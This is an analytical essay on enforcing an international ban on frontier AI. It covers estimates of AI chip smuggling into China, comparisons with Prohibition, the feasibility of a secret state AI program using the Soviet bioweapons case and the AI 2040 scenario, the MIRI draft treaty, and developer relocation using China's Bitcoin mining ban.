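Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Their paper, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It looks far below Epoch's number mainly because it covers only one year and counts chips rather than computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch compared the median figures:

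| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 | | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100e | | 312,000 | 480,000 |

For 2024, Epoch's chip count is about a quarter higher than CNAS's. The gap in computing power is wider because Epoch assumed more of the chips were H100s and H200s and fewer were older A100s. In 2025 smugglers turned to Blackwell chips such as the B200, each with about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. By Epoch's figures, the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds that year while their computing power tripled.

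The next indictment could change all three estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Super Micro case became public. Epoch also borrowed part of its dealer method from Grunewald and Fist, so the similarity of their 2024 figures is only slightly stronger evidence than either figure alone.

### Who bought and who brokered

The Super Micro case is the largest so far. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought servers from Super Micro for about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that a Super Micro co-founder, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker arranged the orders for customers in China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China within a few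 weeks in the spring of 2025. The broker pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, the manager is still at large, and prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

Other cases are much smaller. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes a Texas case in which the defendants exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. One defendant pleaded guilty. In Florida, prosecutors charged four people with using $3.89 million wired from China to buy chips through a real-estate company. Epoch counts 400 A100s in that case, equivalent to 126 H100s in computing power, which makes the Super Micro case more than a thousand times as large.

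American prosecutors had brought five cases over alleged AI chip smuggling, against 14 defendants, by December 1, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prohibition agents opened tens of thousands of cases a year. Investigators find large operations more easily than small ones, so the chip market is probably less concentrated than it appears from court records. Still, if a few brokers handle most of the chips, arresting one could disrupt the supply more than arresting a moonshiner ever did.

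### How far the trade resembles bootlegging

Chip smuggling depends on middlemen, as the liquor trade did. Every known case of diversion in Epoch's data involved middlemen, and in 2024 journalists found more than 70 distributors advertising online. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The chips usually pass through a third country, most often in Southeast Asia.

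Smuggled chips also cost more than legal ones, but the markup is small for a black market. Epoch thinks resale prices may be 1.5 or 2 times the manufacturer's price. One broker sold servers worth about $50 million for $103 million, and another sold $180 million worth for $230 million. Grunewald and Fist found that prices in China were not much higher than in America and that delivery took only a few weeks. According to Fisher's figures, spirits sold for almost four times their old price during Prohibition. The low risk premium on chips suggests that dealers did not expect to get caught.

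In mid-2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had a budget of $191 million and six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Grunewald and Fist calculate that smugglers probably made more than twice the bureau's annual enforcement budget from three reported deals. The White House had asked Congress to raise the total budget to $313 million, but more money would not have removed the limits that Chinese law and an agreement with Beijing place on American investigators inside China. Reselling restricted chips is legal there, which puts China in roughly the position of New York after 1923, when the state repealed its own law enforcing Prohibition.

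Unlike bootleggers, chip smugglers cannot make their product and have to get it from a handful of manufacturers. Each chip also has a serial number and may leave a record wherever it goes. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Outsiders can therefore tell that about 50,000 are unaccounted for, although the records didn't stop anyone from moving them. Grunewald and Fist propose also using software to verify that chips are not in China. The House committee wants Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have security features that detect diversion.

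A chip also needs electricity and maintenance for years after its sale. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, though nobody outside China knows how well other engineers can repair them. If all 660,000 H100e were actual H100s, they would draw about 860 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego. (The real figure is lower, because newer chips do more work per watt.)

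The buyers are mostly ordinary companies. One broker arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a maker of electrical appliances. The House committee cites press reports that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, was building a model on several thousand banned Blackwell chips. An American official later confirmed this to Reuters and said the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia, where DeepSeek was openly advertising for data center engineers. An AI ban would have to deter companies like these, which have assets, staff and addresses. A government willing to enforce a ban would find them much easier to investigate than the customers of an illegal bar.

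### Proof of failure, or a small leak?

The best evidence for the critics comes from 2025. In April the United States stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier rules. In a little over a year, Chinese companies had bought H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100 chips, or roughly 45,000 a quarter. The Financial Times then found that more than $1 billion worth of other Nvidia chips had reached China illegally between April and July. Epoch estimates that these were equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, nearly the same as a quarter of H20 sales before the ban. This suggests that a black market was ready to meet much of the demand when legal supply stopped, though it doesn't show full replacement, because some of the smuggling would have happened anyway.

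Smuggling is small beside legal supply worldwide, as supporters of controls point out, but not in China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers had legally bought about 460,000 H100e of foreign chips in total, almost the same as its estimate of 452,000 for smuggling. They had also acquired about 904,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips. So the controls have not prevented smugglers from becoming one of China's main suppliers. The controls may still have kept the total well below what Chinese companies would have bought in an open market, but measuring the reduction would require knowing that amount.

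Supporters have a stronger case when they say that enforcement was light. Six officers covered half of Asia, which is a poor test of what a serious effort could do. It is hard to say how much such an effort would achieve, because the estimates stop at the end of 2025, before the Super Micro indictment and the November 2026 rule. A sharp rise in the markup on smuggled chips would probably mean that brokers are more worried about arrest or are having more trouble finding chips.

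For an AI ban, what smuggled chips can do matters more than their number. Together, 660,000 H100s could train a model the size of Grok 4 in about three weeks. But typical orders in the 2024 reporting were for a few hundred chips, and a large one was for 2,000. Even DeepSeek's several thousand Blackwells would be a modest cluster. If it had 5,000, they would equal 12,500 H100s and take more than three years to train a model the size of Grok 4. On the public evidence, the black market has supplied many companies working behind the frontier, some of which have learned to do more with each chip, but there is no known case of it equipping a frontier developer. That evidence is incomplete, because half a billion dollars' worth of servers allegedly entered China in a few weeks and the public record does not show where most of them went.

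### Why export controls are a poor test of a worldwide ban

American export controls restrict the sale of AI chips to China, whose government wants them. A Chinese company has to smuggle the chips past American officials, but it can then install them in a normal data center, buy power for them and hire people to run them. Under a treaty that China had joined and meant to enforce, the company would also have to hide the building and the work from its own government. That should make illegal training much harder, unless the government itself is cheating.

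A worldwide ban would also change demand. Chinese companies buy smuggled chips to make AI products that they can sell legally. A company that broke a worldwide ban could not advertise the result, so it would have less reason to pay billions for the chips.

In other ways a ban would be harder to enforce than the chip controls. A company that already owned 100,000 chips for a lawful service could use them for a banned training run without smuggling anything, and export records would not reveal the run because every chip would still be where it was supposed to be.

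Export controls can also succeed without stopping every chip. An American official may reasonably be satisfied if they leave China a year or two behind, even if 3 percent of the world's AI computing power gets past them. By Yudkowsky and Soares's stricter standard, that amount is frightening, because a single developer who managed to collect it all could fill more than six clusters of 100,000 chips each.

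## Could a government run a secret frontier AI program under a ban?

Unlike bootleggers and chip smugglers, a government controls territory, sets its own budget and commands the police. It could probably hide a frontier AI program for years, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Reaching superintelligence first would be much harder, because the program would have far fewer chips than the leading companies have. The most detailed public estimate is that this would take more than a decade, but only if the ban starts early enough.

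Unlike a bootlegger, a government running a secret AI program needs no customers, because it plans to use what it builds, and it doesn't have to evade the local police, who guard the site. The people looking for the program are foreigners, who have no right to enter unless a treaty gives them one. But intelligence agencies watch rival governments much more closely than they watch gangs, and a government that gets caught could face sanctions or bombing. There are also few suspects. According to Astral Codex Ten, no country apart from the United States and China can do much with AI.

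### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it the day it opened for signature, then greatly expanded its biological weapons program. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and other medicines. By the late 1980s Biopreparat had about 30,000 employees at dozens of sites. Estimates for the whole program, including the military's own laboratories, run to around 60,000 people, more than twice the peak workforce at K-25. The program made weapons from anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

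Outsiders had one strong clue, an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, in April 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government publicly suspected a weapons accident, but some prominent Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, later led a team that investigated on site and showed in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

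The scale of the program became clear only in October 1989, about 16 years after the expansion began, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The work continued for a time after his defection. British and American officials confronted Moscow in private and visited four sites in January 1991, where their hosts evaded many of their questions. Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the program in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

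The Soviet biological weapons program is the best evidence that a large state can break a treaty for a long time, but the biological weapons treaty was unusually easy to break. It has no inspectors, and a member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A weapons laboratory also looks much like a vaccine laboratory and doesn't need a power station. A frontier AI program would use far more electricity, but it could probably manage with a few thousand people, so there would be fewer potential defectors.

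The Soviet case also suggests a motive for cheating. Many of the scientists believed that the United States was cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, said he believed this until he toured American sites in late 1991. Under an AI ban without inspections, each side could similarly justify a secret program by convincing itself that the other had one.

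The Soviet Union gained very little from the program. A weapon can't deter people who don't know about it, and using this one against the West would have risked nuclear war. The program met many of its technical goals without changing the balance of power. Superintelligence might be different, because a government that built it first might be able to use it before anyone could respond.

### How many chips could China hide?

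The AI Futures Project modeled a secret Chinese AI program for its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the proposal as delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both can inspect. The project deliberately has the American government make only good decisions, while other governments follow their own interests and cheat when cheating benefits them.

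The team estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80 percent interval, and it assumes that Washington enforces the plan well. The median is 1.5 million H100e, before any allowance for the chance that someone detects the program. For the scenario itself, the team assumed a secret program with about 500,000. The world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029 in the scenario, which gives these amounts:

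| | H100e | Share of the world's AI computing power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low end of the estimate | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Secret program in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median, before detection | 1,500,000 | 0.75% |
| High end of the estimate | 2,800,000 | 1.4% |

Even these small shares are large amounts of computing power by the standards of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of that year. With 1.5 million, a secret program could train a model the size of Grok 4 in about ten days.

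The team's other well-known figure, that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, can make the problem sound smaller. Astral Codex Ten explains it as confidence that American auditors would have access to at least 98.5 percent of China's own chips. Epoch AI estimates that China had roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If it still has a tenth in 2029, the remaining 1.5 percent of its chips would be 300,000 H100e. The median of 1.5 million is five times that, or 7.5 percent of China's chips.

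Chip smuggling offers a rough check on the AI Futures Project's estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate for computing power smuggled into China is 660,000 H100e, which is about 3 percent of the world total in 2025 and more than twice the AI Futures Project's upper figure. The two figures are not directly comparable, because most smuggled chips probably sit in ordinary data centers that China would have to declare under a treaty, and by 2029 those chips would be only a third of a percent of the world total. Still, past enforcement gives little reason to assume that American enforcement would be competent.

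The United States might also cheat. It and its companies have far more chips than China, so a secret American program could be larger than a Chinese one and still use a smaller share of the country's chips. A scenario that assumes the United States complies is of little use in judging that risk, and Chinese negotiators would certainly ask about it.

### How outsiders might find hidden chips

The obvious sign of a large AI program is its electricity use. The Colossus 2 data center draws 946 megawatts for computing power equivalent to 1.1 million H100 chips. At that ratio, the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s would take about 1.3 gigawatts. Chips that do three times as much work per watt would cut this to about 430 megawatts, still more than most factories use. But some factories, such as aluminum smelters, do use that much, and the government under suspicion holds the records that would distinguish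 them from a data center. Satellite images can't settle the question either, so in practice they are mostly a reason to ask for an inspection.

The AI Futures Project relies more on chipmakers' sales records, which investigators could compare with what each country declares. This check is weakest for chips made in China, because Beijing controls those records too. Inspectors in the factories could count chips made after a deal starts, but they would depend on paperwork for older ones. The project assumes that diversion would begin a year before the deal, when no inspectors are present.

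Informants have the best record of exposing secret programs. They exposed Biopreparat and, together with spies, most of the secret enrichment plants. To stay secret for ten years, a program has to keep the loyalty of everyone who works there and everyone who leaves. The AI Futures Project expects that by 2040 other countries could be very confident that no secret program exists, thanks to better lie detectors and AI systems that can inspect a site without revealing its other secrets. In the comments under the announcement, the team estimates a two-thirds or so chance that such lie detectors would exist in a world like the scenario's. The team still thinks a program of 500,000 H100e would very likely be discovered without these tools, but it is less sure.

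Technical monitoring could help more with chips that inspectors already know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programs. The paper warns that many of these technologies have yet to be built or tested under pressure. Astral Codex Ten estimates a wait of one to two years for the monitoring equipment in *AI 2040*.

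Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects to the claim that all this would let the two countries verify a deal without trusting each other. They would still have to trust the first declarations of who owns what, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. Each would also have to believe that the other was not using inspections to spy. Friedman is right, and the first declarations are the most serious gap in detecting a secret program, because inspectors could check every declared chip and still learn nothing about undeclared ones.

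### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that is much stricter than *AI 2040*. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, about a five-hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4, and monitor those above 10^22. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, and countries would gather the chips from these clusters in monitored facilities.

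The threshold of 16 chips follows from the cap of 10^24 operations, though it looks extreme next to a cluster of 100,000. Sixteen H100s running without a break would need about five years to reach the cap. A group that stays below the threshold therefore can't break the cap in any reasonable time unless it secretly links up with other groups.

The draft combines these rules with intelligence sharing, whistleblower protections and inspections of suspicious sites. It also restricts research that would make powerful AI easier to build. MIRI's drafters accept that verification could leak sensitive information. They also accept that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they consider a race to superintelligence worse.

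The MIRI draft's low cap would make a secret program easier to recognize, because almost any large group of AI chips outside a monitored facility would itself be a violation. Inspectors would still have to find the chips. Under *AI 2040*, companies keep training powerful models in approved data centers, so inspectors also have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work.

### How long would a secret program need?

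The forecast of more than a decade depends on how computing power affects the speed of AI research. The AI Futures Project expects AI to increasingly take over that research, so that each generation of models helps build the next faster. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of questions for further work, gives the team's best guess that a tenfold cut in computing power would make this process six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8.

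In the model behind that guess, software improves faster with more research effort, but more slowly as it gets better, because researchers use up the easy ideas. Computing power for experiments makes up nearly all of the research effort that matters in the model. A cut in computing power slows progress by less than the size of the cut, because a program with fewer chips also takes longer to use up the easy ideas.

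If the same relationship holds for cuts larger than tenfold, then

slowdown = (leader's computing power / secret program's computing power)^0.78,

since 10^0.78 is about 6. The scenario has about 100 million H100e working on AI research and development in 2029. Suppose the leading company has a fifth of that, or 20 million. A secret program with 500,000 would have 40 times less and run about 18 times slower. With 1.5 million it would have 13 times less and run about 7.5 times slower.

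The scenario's own result is close to the first of these. A reader points out in the comments that the restrictions take full effect in early 2030, and that superintelligence arrives in 2031 if the race continues, while the secret program takes until about 2044. The secret program therefore needs about 14 years for work that would otherwise take one. The team replied that the program would have far fewer chips than a normal project.

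But with the median of 1.5 million H100e, the rough calculation gives about seven and a half years, with a range of four to ten years across Larsen's interval. "More than a decade" therefore seems to depend on the secret program getting much less compute than the median estimate, perhaps because it has to stay small to avoid detection. The time also increases with the leader's compute, which the calculation takes to be 20 million H100e.

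The calculation also leaves out chip failure, which would slow or stop a secret program that couldn't replace its chips. One reader suggests that most chips would fail after about five years of use. The calculation also omits what a secret program could learn from others. *AI 2040* would make all AI research public, which would give the program every published improvement. To limit this, *AI 2040* proposes to let AI advance mainly through more computing power in approved data centers and to hold back new algorithms, which, unlike chips, spread to secret programs.

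A secret program could also avoid training its own model if spies copied the weights of the best legal one. The plan limits the connections out of approved data centers so tightly that copying a model over the network would take decades. Larsen still lists preventing theft among the open questions, and says that team members had different intuitions about secret programs and remain substantially uncertain.

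### What if the ban starts late?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. Its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. If these forecasts are right, a deal in 2029 would come too late to have the effect it has in the scenario.

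Moving the deal to the start of 2027 would not change the ratio of computing power much. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and has 200 million three years later in the scenario. The total therefore roughly doubles each year and would be about 43 million at the start of 2027. A secret program with the median share of 0.75 percent would then have about 320,000 H100e. The leading company would be smaller in the same proportion, so the secret program would be slower by the same factor.

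The amount of work left depends on when the ban starts. If three months of unrestricted progress remain, multiplying by 7.5 gives less than two years. Before it changed its forecasts, the AI Futures Project likewise thought the position would be very good if a deal began a year before AI could fully automate coding, as in the scenario, and much more worrying if it began afterwards. An early ban would also have to start before the monitoring equipment is ready, which would probably raise the share of chips that a government could divert.

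A longer program also gives outsiders more time to find it. The Soviet biological program and the five secret enrichment programs in Iraq, Iran and North Korea stayed hidden for about ten years on average, with a range of roughly one to sixteen. That corresponds to a chance of discovery of around 10 percent a year. It is a crude rate based on six programs, and it leaves out any that nobody has found. Combined with the slowdowns above, it gives the following results:

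| Unrestricted work left when the ban starts | Years needed with 1.5 million H100e | Chance of staying hidden that long | Years needed with 500,000 H100e | Chance of staying hidden that long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 23 | 9% | 53 | under 1% |
| 1 year | 7.5 | 45% | 18 | 16% |
| 3 months | 1.9 | 82% | 4.4 | 63% |

(The 2027 amounts would be smaller than the column headings, but the years would be the same because only the ratio to the leader matters.)

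The exact percentages are unreliable, but the differences between the rows are large enough to hold even if the estimates are far off. A secret program would be unlikely to succeed if the ban started three years before superintelligence, but a competent one would more likely than not finish undetected if the ban started only three months before. The November forecasts therefore undermine the reassuring result, unless governments act very soon or superintelligence takes longer to arrive than forecast.

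### A program that exists and a program that wins

People who expect secret programs can point to both history and incentives. Besides the Soviet case, the United States did not officially admit that its spy satellite agency, the National Reconnaissance Office, existed until 1992, 31 years after founding it. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* points out that if two countries agree on a limit, each can still gain an advantage by secretly going a little beyond it. Greater fear of AI would lead them to agree on a lower limit, but each would still be tempted to exceed it.

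Another participant argues that governments frightened enough to dismantle their own chip industries would probably not attempt a secret program, and puts the chance that espionage would expose one above 70 percent, after which the country responsible could expect to be bombed. This is plausible for a government that believes superintelligence would kill its makers too, although the Soviet scientists made tons of smallpox knowing it was dangerous.

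Even if a government cheats, a ban can still greatly reduce its chance of building superintelligence. Without a ban, several companies would be openly working toward superintelligence with millions of chips each. A government cheating on a ban would have a small fraction of those chips and would have to keep thousands of people quiet. Critics who argue that a secret program is likely would also need to show that it would probably succeed before concluding that a ban would be useless.

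Discovery would not necessarily stop a secret program. North Korea showed its centrifuges to American visitors and went on enriching uranium. The 45 percent in the table is the chance of finishing undetected, so the chance of finishing at all is higher if other governments would hesitate to act. *AI 2040* tries to make the threat of punishment credible by having each side put its newest chips where the other could destroy them. Destroying them would take away a cheating government's legal computing power, but its hidden chips might survive.

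A secret program might also be worth the risk without reaching superintelligence, since it could aim to be ahead when the treaty collapses. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades before Russia and the United States let them lapse, and that the 2015 Iran deal barely lasted two years. If an AI treaty failed after ten years of hidden work, a government could resume the race immediately with better methods than its rivals.

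How much that lead matters depends on how advanced everyone else's AI is. Under *AI 2040*, legal AI keeps improving until it matches the best human experts, so a small secret program would have powerful competition. The AI Futures Project concedes that the same program might matter more under a complete halt. It imagines a program with 100,000 hidden chips in 2040, in a world that has given up advanced computing. By then the program has made its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research, with nobody else close. Supporters of a halt reply that such a program would still have to build factories, robots and weapons before it could dominate anyone, and that these would be easy to notice in a world with few of them.

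The legal chips in *AI 2040* also pose a risk. Larsen cites researcher Tom Davidson's criticism that they are like "dry tinder". If the deal broke down, governments could quickly use an enormous stock of computing power for the research it had forbidden. A government with that option might break the treaty openly rather than run a secret program. Larsen agrees that limiting the number of chips instead would be easier to enforce, and wants someone to work out a version of the plan that does so.

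Better algorithms could make all of these estimates obsolete. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, which is also a common rough estimate for the human brain. If researchers found algorithms that learn as efficiently as a brain does, 1.5 million hidden H100s could run something like 1.5 million human-level minds, and having 130 times as many chips would matter much less. This possibility is the best argument for MIRI's restrictions on research. The AI Futures Project worries that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe. Another participant points out that the restrictions might not prevent a secret program. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories to enforce them, both governments would learn of the breakthrough, and each could use it without the other knowing.

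## Would developers move to countries without a ban?

Some developers would probably try to move, but whether they could continue their work would depend on which countries had joined the ban. If only the United States banned frontier AI, Chinese companies could keep developing it with the chips and staff they already have, so no one would need to move for the work to continue. If China and the countries that make AI chips also joined, a company that moved to a country without a ban would struggle to get enough chips.

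### A ban by the United States alone

Some supporters of a ban agree with Mindplex that work stopped in one country would continue elsewhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

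These are estimates of when someone would reach today's frontier, and superintelligence could be much further off. Catching up is also easier than leading. Chinese developers can now distill American models, but they would lose that help once they caught up. They would also have far fewer chips than American companies have now. Progress might therefore slow considerably after the first six months, though American researchers who moved to China would offset some of the slowdown.

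Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, opposed the Sanders–Casar bill on the day its sponsors announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) objects that the ban would be permanent and would bind only one country, which makes it "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He would consider a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, and recommends wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Under that wording, companies could build more capable and autonomous systems once they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could align and control those systems.

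A pause of several years would give Chinese companies time to overtake, so Marcus's point about falling behind counts against this alternative too. But a pause could lead fewer companies to relocate than a permanent ban. A company that expects to resume work at home has a reason to wait and to spend money on proving its systems safe. Under a permanent ban, it would have to leave or give up that business.

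Neither sponsor seems to have replied to Marcus directly. Sanders and Casar would back up international talks with export controls and coordination among allies, but they would not make the American ban wait for other countries. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he responds that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair argument against self-regulation, but it doesn't address what Chinese companies would do.

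Sanders came closer to an answer when a reporter asked him what would happen if China reached superintelligence first. TMZ's *Sen. Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on A.I. Superintelligence* (2026) paraphrases his reply as "nobody wins". Sanders wanted Presidents Trump and Xi to negotiate a joint ban, and pointed out that Reagan and Gorbachev had reached nuclear agreements without trusting each other. But Trump told the UN General Assembly that same month that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. In June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China.

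### What happened when China banned Bitcoin mining

The closest natural experiment is China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining. Like AI development, mining takes large numbers of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Miners use their chips to make enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and whoever finds an answer first receives new coins. Most miners join pools, which combine their members' guesses and share the winnings. The hashrate, the number of guesses per second, measures how much mining is going on. One exahash per second (EH/s) is 10^18 guesses per second.

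China had 75.5 percent of the world's reported Bitcoin mining in September 2019, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021), an update from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Its share was already falling sharply before the government ordered miners to stop in June 2021, as Rauchs (2021) had reported a few months earlier. After the order, the computing power used for mining worldwide fell by 38 percent, roughly China's share at the time. Chinese miners had evidently switched off most of their machines at once, and mining pools reported no mining in China in July or August.

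Miners in other countries profited immediately, because Bitcoin pays out about the same number of coins each day however many machines compete for them. With 38 percent of the competition gone, each remaining machine could expect 1 / (1 − 0.38), or about 1.6 times as many coins as before. Chinese owners also shipped machines abroad. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts the low point of the world's hashrate at 57 EH/s on June 27. By late December the hashrate was 194 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248 EH/s.

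| Share of world mining | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 34.3% (June) | 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

Reported mining in China jumped from nothing in August to 30.5 EH/s in September (22.3 percent of the world total). CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) and the Cambridge researchers both questioned this jump, because nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. The researchers' data come from mining pools, which record where members appear to connect from, and a miner can fake that location by routing the connection through another country. Ireland and Germany, where the researchers know of no significant mining, together accounted for 9 percent of the reported total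 in August. Many Chinese miners had probably kept working through the summer and hidden their location this way.

Routing through a distant country slows the connection and reduces a miner's winnings. After the initial shock, miners seem to have felt safe enough to use servers inside China again, so they reappeared in the data. They hid from the authorities by using electricity from outside the grid and spreading their machines over many small sites. Applying the Cambridge shares to the world total gives a guessing rate in China of about 41 EH/s in June 2021, the month of the crackdown, and about 40 EH/s in January 2022, when the miners were operating illegally.

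The latest estimates come from Luxor, a mining services company. They combine pool data with records of machine sales and software, so they are not strictly comparable with Cambridge's. Luxor put China's share at 14 percent in late 2025, according to TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025). By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 12.2 percent, or about 115 EH/s, behind only the United States and Russia. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) links the decline to enforcement in Xinjiang. If the machines use 20 joules per trillion guesses, as recent models typically do, 115 EH/s takes about 2.3 gigawatts. So five years after the ban, illegal miners in China are probably using more than twice as much power as the world's largest AI data center.

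China's ban on cryptocurrency mining moved a large part of the industry out of the country, and China's share of mining is now about a third of what it was in June 2021. But the ban reduced mining worldwide for only about six months. An AI ban with the same results would fail, because its supporters want to stop superintelligence everywhere and would gain little from moving its development to other countries.

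Some of the countries that took in miners soon became less welcoming. Kazakhstan's share of mining more than doubled by August 2021, but after repeated power cuts the government raised taxes and began cracking down on unregistered miners. Russia has plenty of energy and a long border with China, yet it lost share in the months after the ban, perhaps because its central bank was lobbying to outlaw mining. An AI company planning to spend billions of dollars in a permissive country would have to worry about similar reversals.

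A ban may also exempt the government that imposes it. Venezuela reaffirmed its nationwide ban on cryptocurrency mining in May 2026, but Philpot's estimate of mining there rose 20 percent the next quarter. The state does most of the mining, using electricity that the national grid can't carry.

### How frontier AI differs from mining

Cryptocurrency mining machines work independently and earn as much per guess in a shed as in a warehouse, so an owner can divide a large operation among a hundred hidden sites at little cost. Dividing an AI training run among just eight sites can waste about a third of the computing power, so developers would find it much harder to continue frontier training this way than Chinese miners did to continue mining.

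Cryptocurrency miners also start earning within days of plugging a machine back in, and they can sell the coins anywhere without having to find customers for a particular product. A frontier AI developer has to pay for months of experiments and training before it has anything to sell. To restart illegally, it would need investors who are willing to wait and to risk losing everything if the authorities find out.

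In one respect, though, AI is easier to move. Miners had to ship their machines abroad, but an AI developer can rent chips in another country and send its code and weights there over a network. The move might take only days if a suitable cluster were available, but one would be hard to find because large clusters are expensive and their owners rarely leave them idle.

### Where could a developer go?

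A relocating developer would first need chips, and most of them are in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to a ban. In a 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found about 75 percent of the computing power in the United States and 15 percent in China. The dataset covers only a fraction of the world's chips, and Epoch's later estimate for China is closer to 10 percent. On those figures, all other countries together would have had the equivalent of 2 to 3 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, while OpenAI alone had 1.7 million. A relocating company of that size would need most of the chips outside the United States and China, which other people are already using.

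Chinese companies have already moved some of their training abroad to get around American restrictions. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centers, where they could rent Nvidia chips that the United States would not let them buy in China, so they did not need to smuggle any. This is better evidence than Bitcoin mining of what AI developers do when a government restricts them.

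The United States closed part of this gap in November 2026 with its rule on remote access to chips. The threshold for Chinese customers is about 760 H100s, which is strict because that many chips would take more than 50 years to train a model the size of Grok 4. Officials have had only a few weeks to enforce the rule, so it is too early to know how well it works. The United States might use a similar rule to pursue American companies that went abroad to escape a ban at home.

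The Gulf states may be the most attractive destination outside China, because they have money, energy and governments that want an AI industry. In May 2025 OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, part of a campus planned for five gigawatts. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to chips, one gigawatt could run the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100 chips, roughly two-thirds of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. However, the project depends on Nvidia chips, and the United States could refuse to license their export.

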